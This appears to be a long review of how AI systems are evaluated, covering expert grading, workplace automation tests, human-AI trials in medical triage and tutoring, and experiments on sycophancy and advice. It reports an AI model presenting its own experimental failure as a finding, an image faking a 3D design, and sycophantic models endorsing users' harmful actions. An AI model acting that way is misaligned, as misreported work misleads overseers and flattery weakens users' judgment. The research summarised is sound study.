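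Paying professionals to compare every new model is expensive, so AI judges are an obvious substitute. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A small average difference may hide important failures. The Center describes an image from GPT-5.5 that was supposed to show a 3D design. A judge had to open the design file and inspect the shapes to discover that the image was fake, and a model that can't operate the software can't do that.

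### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch AI ran a smaller and stricter test on its own work, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, with one attempt and no human help. Epoch then scored the work against a list of what it expects from its staff, where 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task.

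The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did best at coding and data analysis. On a research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models, which someone reading only the final report could easily have believed.

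Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models the following month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employer's standard for employees. That includes the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

It is harder to say how far short the models fall. Marking work against a list of requirements makes near misses common. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 35% of the time. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would take people weeks, shows a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of criteria when the benchmark came out, but it met all of them on just 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

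Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks that models can do makes sense for tracking what remains difficult, but it means that models will keep failing the tasks that are left. The test has so few tasks, all from one organisation, that its result is more useful as a warning about benchmark scores than as an estimate of how much office work AI can do.

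### Unclear requests, revision and checking

The agents in METR's study had to guess what vague requests meant, whereas a colleague could have asked. The agents that failed for choosing the wrong function name also had to guess. OpenAI notes that open-source requests and patches often come out of long discussions between contributors and maintainers. A benchmark that includes only the request and the final code leaves out most of what people worked out in those discussions.

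Newer tests include some of the disorder of real work. AA-Briefcase scatters the information an agent needs across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells training data, includes incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client asks whether to sell a flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly replied that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that the client would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale is delayed. An expert can mark the agent down for this omission only if the test gave it a chance to notice the deadline.

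These tests still score a single submission, whereas in an office, rejected work goes back with comments. METR's main result also counts a patch that needs two minutes of tidying as a rejection, the same as one that needs rewriting, though the first is far more useful. A better measure would be the total time people spend before they have something they can use.

That time includes checking. Suppose a task takes a professional h hours, checking the AI's version takes c hours, and the work is acceptable with probability p. If the professional redoes everything that fails, the expected time is

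time with AI = c + (1 − p) × h

This saves time only when c is less than p × h. For a four-hour task with a 50% chance of acceptable work, checking has to take less than two hours. If checking takes half an hour, the professional spends 2.5 hours on average and saves 1.5. If it takes three hours, using the AI adds an hour on average. A higher acceptance rate doesn't help if the remaining mistakes are so hard to find that checking takes longer. The formula also leaves out the effects of mistakes that the professional misses.

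METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took (c in this calculation) and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves (h). But a reviewer working through a batch of other people's old problems may check differently from a developer who needs the code that afternoon. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed developers down in its early 2025 trial.

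## Experiments in which people do a task with the model

Expert reviewers judge work that a model has done alone, but most people use a model for part of a job and do the rest themselves. Researchers can test this by giving people a task, letting them use the model, and marking what they produce. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general framework called HALIE. Crowd workers used one of four models to chat, answer quiz questions, solve crosswords, summarise texts or write metaphors, and the researchers recorded each step of 1,015 sessions. They measured both the process and the result, and collected opinions from users and outside judges. Models that were more accurate alone usually helped people more, with some exceptions. On nutrition questions, a much smaller model was the least accurate of the four alone, but its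 users tied for the highest accuracy. The quiz had only six questions per subject, so chance may explain some of these reversals.

### A trial of medical advice

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

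*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a medical problem. The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache on a night out, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

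The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant responded to up to two scenarios as though they were the patient, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming any one condition from the doctors' list counted as success.

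The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. This let them follow the correct answer from the model to the participant.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

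The models alone averaged 94.9%. The score fell by about 26 percentage points when a person had to describe the case to the model, and by at least another 34 between the model's replies and the person's final answer. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, but the margins of error for the conversation scores, about 6 points either way, overlap.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 33% of the chatbot users succeeded, this ratio would mean about 46% in the control group. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions the doctors had marked as red flags.

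The scoring probably exaggerates the fall from 94.9%. Wrong guesses were not penalized, so a longer list had a better chance of success. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while the models mentioned 2.21 per conversation. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups answered the same questions under the same rules.

Choosing the right care matters more to a patient than naming the illness, but the models were much worse at it. Working alone, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. Their users chose correctly in under 44.2% of cases, not significantly different from the control group. Random guessing would have given 20%. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care.

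### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

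The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign. The example may be better evidence of the model's failure to ask how the headache began, which a doctor would want to know after hearing about a terrible headache and a stiff neck.

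Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of those on participants' final lists, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Professionals can have a similar problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a 2026 experiment, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each, along with a model's answers, some of which were wrong. The invitations didn't mention the errors. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when it was wrong.

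### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. But in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, while under 20% of its users gave a correct answer for that scenario. Across the scenarios, the models' exam scores had little relation to users' results.

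The lack of a relation is less conclusive than the size of the gap. Some scenarios had so few matching questions that noise could hide a real relation. Tinnitus had only six, so a single answer changes its score by 17 points. Three models are also too few to show whether MedQA would rank models correctly for this purpose. The comparison does show that users can do poorly with a model that has a passing score.

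The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated users. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, and both rates overestimated how well the human participants did.

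The simulated patients were also much more uniform than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. When their accuracy on a scenario was 10 points higher, real participants' accuracy was only about 2 to 3 points higher. Their accuracy at naming conditions had no relation to that of real participants. These results come from one simple prompt, and better simulations may match people more closely.

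The team added the tests of models alone, including the exam and simulation comparisons, after preregistering the trial. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group was part of the original plan, so it deserves more weight.

### Role-played illness and older models

An obvious objection to the trial is that the participants were not ill. They received £2.25 and had no pain or fear to make them try harder. They also had only a written scenario to go on, so they couldn't check where it hurt when a chatbot asked, as a real patient could.

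However, the scenario gave participants a clear description of the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that real patients often start with a vague worry or play down what is wrong, and that tests on ready-made cases skip this stage. Real use could therefore be harder than the trial. All four groups had the same artificial task, so role play alone doesn't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, but the gap might differ among real patients. Google has tested a chatbot with 98 real patients at one hospital, but without a comparison group (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026).

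Another limit is that the study used only ten scenarios, all involving fairly common conditions. Thousands of responses can give a precise estimate for these ten cases, but Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ for rarer illnesses or unusual symptoms.

Much better models have also replaced the three in this study since the team collected its data between August and October 2024. But Llama 3 already named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time when it had the full scenario, so a lack of medical knowledge in the models wasn't the participants' main problem. A newer model would help more if it asked about missing symptoms and made its main conclusion hard to overlook. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested whether newer models ask about missing symptoms, with and without a short instruction about how to handle a patient's first contact. It used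 no participants, so it can't show whether people would make better decisions as a result.

A later trial in China, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, should be more informative. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as completed at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. According to the trial summary on Syfrah, it randomly assigned laypeople to DeepSeek or a search engine, and also compares them with DeepSeek alone and with doctors. This closely matches the British design, so the trial could show whether the same gap appears with a different model and in a different country.

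Search engines have changed too. AI summaries of search results were still in limited use when the British participants took part, so a control group in 2026 would probably use more AI.

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's supervisors, said medical chatbots need testing similar to clinical trials of new medicines. The trial supports this view, but such testing is slow. The trial was published almost 16 months after the last participant took part.

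### Turning a benchmark into conversations

The exam questions and the scenarios in the medical trial were different tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from involving people. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same questions throughout. The 396 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, and covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement.

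In the main study, the researchers recruited 650 people in the United States. Each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Participants earned ten cents for every correct answer. Some had to try each question alone before using the chatbot, while others could use it straight away. Including two pilots, ChatBench contains 7,336 conversations and about 144,000 answers, most of them from models working alone.

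The gap between a model's score alone and the accuracy of people using it depended heavily on how the researchers tested the model alone. Many leaderboards require a model to reply with just the letter of its choice. When the prompt included worked examples, scores from this method differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the researchers let the models write a full answer and then extracted the choice, the average difference fell to 10 points. About half of the apparent gap between the benchmark and use therefore came from an unnatural answer format, which is easy to fix.

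The table uses the full-answer method and the participants who could use the chatbot straight away.

| Subject | Model | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78% | 99% | 92% |
| | Llama | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school maths | GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 70% |
| | Llama | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28% | 73% | 52% |
| | Llama | 40% | 41% | 46% |
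| Physics | GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| | Llama | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral judgement | GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 79% |
| | Llama | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In maths and physics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama roughly matched Llama alone in maths. On moral questions, they were 23 points more accurate than Llama alone but 7 points less accurate than people alone, though the 7-point difference could be due to chance.

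The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference between them. GPT-4o's average lead was 25 points when the models worked alone and 9 points when people used them. For participants who tried each question first, it was 5 points. A company choosing between an expensive model and a small one that runs on a phone might reasonably decide differently after seeing the results with users.

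To see why the results differed, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% followed the pattern assumed in the benchmark, in which the participant asks nearly the original question, gets an answer and submits it. They also looked at conversations that failed on questions GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, often after the participant had asked something slightly different or left out a necessary detail.

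Most of the loss on these questions therefore occurred because the model did not give a correct answer, whereas medical participants more often received a correct suggestion but did not use it. This difference may be because ChatBench's participants could recognise the right answer among four options, while the medical participants had to write their own.

Participants also couldn't copy and paste the question, which made asking harder than it often is. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone with a question in their head. That is realistic for someone with a stomach ache, but a student with a worksheet would probably paste or photograph the question.

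Participants who answered each question before and after using the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. At these rates, someone who got 50 of 100 questions right alone would gain 27 correct answers and lose 5, for a total of 72.

The ChatBench result looks much better than that of the medical trial, where chatbots didn't help, but the comparison groups were different. People working alone in ChatBench had no outside help, while the medical control group could search the web. A search engine might have produced much of the same improvement in ChatBench.

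It was also hard to predict which questions people would get right. Across individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy on its own and people's accuracy when using it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had differed only by chance. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63.

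The researchers also trained a simulated user on real conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its results correlated with real people's accuracy at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama, up from about 0.4 before the training. These correlations are better than those for the simulated patients, but Llama's accuracy alone gave 0.61 on the same questions, so the simulated user added little there.

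### Plans that people like and plans that help

People in these experiments used whatever help they were given. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell in advance which help will work for them. The result matters for RLHF and for voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, because both collect opinions from people who usually haven't acted on the model's responses.

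The study used 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. For each question, a language model wrote two plans that guided the reader towards the answer without revealing it. The 126 participants chose the plan they expected to be more helpful. They then received one of the two at random and followed it one step at a time, using a calculator or a Wikipedia search. They had three minutes per question. The study collected 5,584 choices and 4,388 attempts.

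Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would already know the answer the second time. A plan might therefore look good merely because abler people happened to receive it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each person a skill, θ, and each combination of question and plan a difficulty, β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

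This is the equation that turns a reward model's scores into a predicted preference, with an added term, γ, that sets how strongly skill affects success. The researchers also accounted for how quickly people reached correct answers. For each question, they counted the plan with the lower difficulty as more helpful.

They then checked how often other ways of choosing a plan picked the same one. Guessing would be right half the time.

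| Way of choosing between two plans | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most participants preferred | 52% | 56% |
| Plan that GPT-4o preferred as an AI judge | 59% | 56% |
| Plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% |
| Plan that each of six reward models preferred | 51–60% | 51–53% |

These figures probably make every method look worse than it is. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers couldn't always identify the more helpful one. If two plans had true success rates of 75% and 60%, and each had seven attempts, a judge who always picked the better plan would agree with the measured winner only about 72% of the time, counting accuracy alone.

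Another comparison in the study avoids this problem. Because the researchers assigned plans at random, they could compare people who got the plan they wanted with people who got the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate. This is the best evidence that participants' preferences were a poor guide to what would help them, so training a model on each user's own preferences wouldn't have solved that problem.

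Participants tended to prefer shorter plans and, in trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. These features had little connection with success in maths, although shorter plans helped somewhat in trivia. The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one case, the question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Most participants preferred a plan that required a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the search into two, and everyone who used it succeeded. This would have been hard to foresee without trying the search.

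Familiarity also misled people. One maths problem gave a basketball player's points over 15 games and asked for the average number of three-point shots per game. Participants chose between two plans, both mathematically correct. Most chose the one that used the season's totals, perhaps because adding everything up first is a common way to find an average. Only 30% of those who followed it were right on the first try, while everyone who followed the other plan, which started by finding the points per game, got it right.

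The same problem explains why checking that a plan is correct isn't enough. In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, both people and agents failed most often because they carried out a valid step badly. People and agents may fail at different steps, which could be why an agent's success only weakly predicted a person's. For example, the agent saw a short extract from each Wikipedia page, while people could open the whole page and search within it.

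HALIE's crossword players had also felt helped without always doing better. They rated one of OpenAI's models as the most helpful on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their letter accuracy on only one, and on another its users did worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that confident, fluent mistakes may have seemed helpful.

Balepur and colleagues conclude that developers should train models on how well people do with the models' help. This would be useful where success is easy to measure, but the study doesn't show that people's preferences are worthless. Capable models wrote the plans and the researchers checked them, so participants were usually choosing between two reasonable options. They might easily have rejected a bad plan. The method is also expensive, since this study cost about $4,000 for 300 questions.

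### What short tasks can and can't show

The main strength of these experiments is that they can separate a model's effect from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. People who consult chatbots about their health may differ from others in age, education or how ill they are, but random assignment spreads these differences across the groups. Developers can also use recordings of the conversations to find what to fix, such as the missing symptoms and overlooked suggestions in the medical trial.

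However, a half-hour experiment mostly measures how people do before they have had much practice. HALIE's quiz players learned to include the possible answers in their messages, and some discovered that an older model worked better if they typed the start of a sentence for it to finish. Participants in the study of plans also became faster and more accurate with practice. Regular users of a medical chatbot might likewise do better than the participants in the medical trial, but they might also become too trusting and check less. The trial couldn't detect either effect because each participant had at most two scenarios.

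In most of these experiments, the researchers also decided what people would ask about and required them to use the model. In everyday life, people choose when to ask for help. They can stop using a chatbot for crosswords once they learn it is bad at them, and they may never think to ask it about a dangerous symptom.

These experiments can miss rare events, such as life-threatening advice given once in 1,000 conversations. Small studies of whether models help novices with biology have the same limitation.

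Participants in the medical tasks only had to select an option on a web page. Someone who correctly chooses the emergency department there might still wait until morning when the pain is real. Researchers have to follow real patients after the conversation to find out whether advice changes what patients do and whether they recover.

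## Experiments on harm to users and on misuse

Developers often report a model's safety as a refusal rate, the share of plainly harmful requests on a benchmark that it declines. This rate doesn't measure harm from answers to ordinary questions, such as when someone asks whether to apologise to a friend and gets advice that makes matters worse. If a model declines 95 of 100 harmful requests, the rate also doesn't show whether the other five answers would help anyone do something they couldn't have done with a search engine.

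Both gaps concern what people do after reading a reply, which tests of the model alone cannot measure. Research on sycophancy was slow to include human participants. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found five main ways of measuring sycophancy in models, but no evaluation of how people perceive it. Several later experiments have tested sycophantic models with participants.

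### Sycophantic advice about conflicts

The best-known of these experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first measured how often 11 models side with the user, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how this affects people.

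For the first part, an AI judge read the models' replies to people who described something they had done or planned to do. The researchers calculated

action endorsement rate = replies that affirm the action / (replies that affirm it + replies that object to it)

On 3,027 general requests for advice, the human advisers' rate was 39%. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models averaged 47%. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every chosen post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

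In the main result, models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The human rate was 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts. A fair-minded person who read all 2,000 would sometimes disagree with the forum, so some of the models' 51% affirmation rate may reflect ordinary disagreement rather than flattery. For the general requests, the typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies, and the rate excludes the rest. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted replies in other ways and when they used paid online workers' judgments of the Reddit posts as the baseline.

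Critics have also questioned which people the models should be compared with. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University wrote to *Science* that highly rated comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, where people also flatter each other, as Simanaitis (2026) recounts in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepts that no single baseline is right, since people use the same model as adviser, editor and assistant. But it argues that strangers with no stake in the conflict are a reasonable standard for a system that many users consider neutral. Even if a friend would be as flattering as a chatbot, the chatbot's flattery could still be harmful.

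The experiments with people don't depend on this comparison. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had decided that the person who posted was in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. One experiment, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like. The other, with 801, also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

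In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The agreeable version was realistic in that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

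The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, or from 0 to 7 for trust. Moral trust means believing that the adviser is honest and well-meaning.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
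| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who got the sycophantic replies were less willing to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. They also trusted the adviser more and were more inclined to return to it. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views, but willingness to repair the conflict still fell by about 10%, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.75 points.

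Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author changed people's judgments of the conflict. People rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but flattery influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI, so labeling replies as AI-written may not protect users. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) also reports that participants considered the flattering and non-flattering AI models equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery. The models seldom told people outright that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language.

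These results are the clearest example so far of people preferring the more harmful model. A company that asked users to vote between the two versions of GPT-4o would probably choose the one that left people less willing to reconcile. Using those ratings for RLHF would then train the next model to flatter.

However, the design has an important gap, because every participant got either approval or disapproval, and nobody got a neutral reply or no reply. In the live chats, average willingness to repair the conflict was roughly 4.9 after the critical model and 4.4 after the sycophantic one. This difference could mean that the sycophantic model lowered willingness, that the critical model raised it, or both. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but participants often took them as agreement. Asking participants for their ratings before the chat as well as after it would have helped to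 identify the cause.

Another complication is that nobody knows who was at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. The critical model condemned the user regardless of the facts. A user whose flatmate had treated them badly, for example, would have been correct to think they were in the right, and the critical model might have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgment because the forum had at least reached a verdict on them.

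The main outcomes were also intentions rather than actions. In the imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody sent the messages, and the researchers didn't follow up the real conflicts to see who apologised.

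Testing a single chat also can't reveal the effects of months of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and looked at effects over time. They found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. If that holds up in ordinary use, the harm would extend to relationships the user never discussed with a chatbot.

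### Personal advice and later well-being

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population, and each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers followed up with participants two to three weeks later.

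The trial divided the advice conversations into eight versions, which differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete steps or general advice, and whether it had access to the participant's personal details. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, where the chatbot also gave advice, the figure was 59.5%. People followed serious advice about as readily as trivial advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the model's advice. Including personal details in the model's instructions raised the overall figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

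The advice didn't improve people's well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, as might be expected after 20 minutes talking about a bad job or a failing relationship. By the follow-up, the difference was close to zero (−0.02 on the study's combined well-being score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed the advice did improve more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

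The advice may still have been good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked models' answers above the most popular Reddit answers to the same requests, including for effectiveness. Sound advice can also take longer than three weeks to change a general well-being score. For example, a good suggestion about a CV might lead to a better job in six months. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

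The researchers also looked for harmful messages in the trial. A second model checked every message before participants saw it and replaced any that seemed dangerous. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The true number could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the filter had caught. Extra safety instructions didn't clearly reduce the rate, though an improvement would be hard to detect with so few harmful messages.

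Averages can hide a few people who get much worse, so the researchers also counted those whose anxiety or depression scores had risen into the clinical range. Around 6% to 8% had worsened by these measures, with similar rates in every group. This is mildly reassuring, but the hobby group had only about 256 people, so a rate of 7% is uncertain by about 3 points either way. If advice from the model had seriously harmed one user in a hundred, the trial would probably not have detected it.

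The participants also differ from the people in the most worrying news reports, who talked to chatbots for weeks or months, often while already in distress. For ethical reasons, the trial used one short conversation and a general sample. Its results apply to GPT-4o with an added filter, and Luettgau and colleagues warn against treating them as proof that AI advice is safe.

### Personalised models and repeated use

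Chatbots increasingly use earlier conversations or other information about a person. It seems plausible that this would make people trust them more and be more influenced by them. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells personalised assistants, tested this over five days in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots, and everyone talked to theirs about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third received no information about the user.

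The 992 people in the analysis felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and found it more competent and useful. But these ratings rose about as fast when the chatbot wasn't personalised. Personalisation also had no clear effect on regret about sharing information, or on how many of the AI's impossible suggestions people accepted in a test of over-reliance.

Some null results may reflect effects too small for the study to detect. The team planned for 1,140 participants so that it could reliably detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, and it analysed only people who finished all five days. Questionnaires can also miss changes in behaviour. People whose chatbot remembered them didn't report opening up more than others did, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day.

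After the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with the ordinary one. But on the first day, the memory of the chatbot that had one was still empty, so it differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions to personalise replies. The wording of those instructions, rather than personalisation itself, probably put people off.

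The most troubling finding was that, after five days, people with the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been at the start. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile didn't show this decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. This explanation is speculative, and the difference between the profile group and the ordinary group was statistically significant only for asking experts. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't establish how much of the decline the conversations caused.

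Akbulut and colleagues also summarise earlier trials with 3,534 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, which gives finer control than written instructions. This behaviour had some effect on people's attachment to the AI. Memory of earlier chats had no effect on social or emotional health, though it made people more likely to see the AI as a friend instead of a tool. Across both projects, how a model behaves and how often people use it seem to matter more than how much information it has about them.

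### A well-being app for students

Repeated conversations with an AI can also be good for people, at least when a product is built for that purpose. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie asks students how they feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as writing a journal or complimenting someone. The trial randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. The researchers asked the app group to use it at least twice a week, and these students averaged about three and a half days a week.

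By the sixth week, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waiting-list group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Over the six weeks, the app group's loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience grew more. Their mindfulness and general flourishing held steady, while both declined in the waiting-list group. The app had no clear effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

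Two of the six authors are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection at the colleges, reported no conflict of interest. The team preregistered the trial, but an independent repeat would be more convincing.

The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The trial tested about a dozen main outcomes, and the six significant trends had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None of the six would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Six results in the same direction would be unlikely to occur by chance if the outcomes were independent, but some of them are related, since people who feel less lonely usually also report more belonging.

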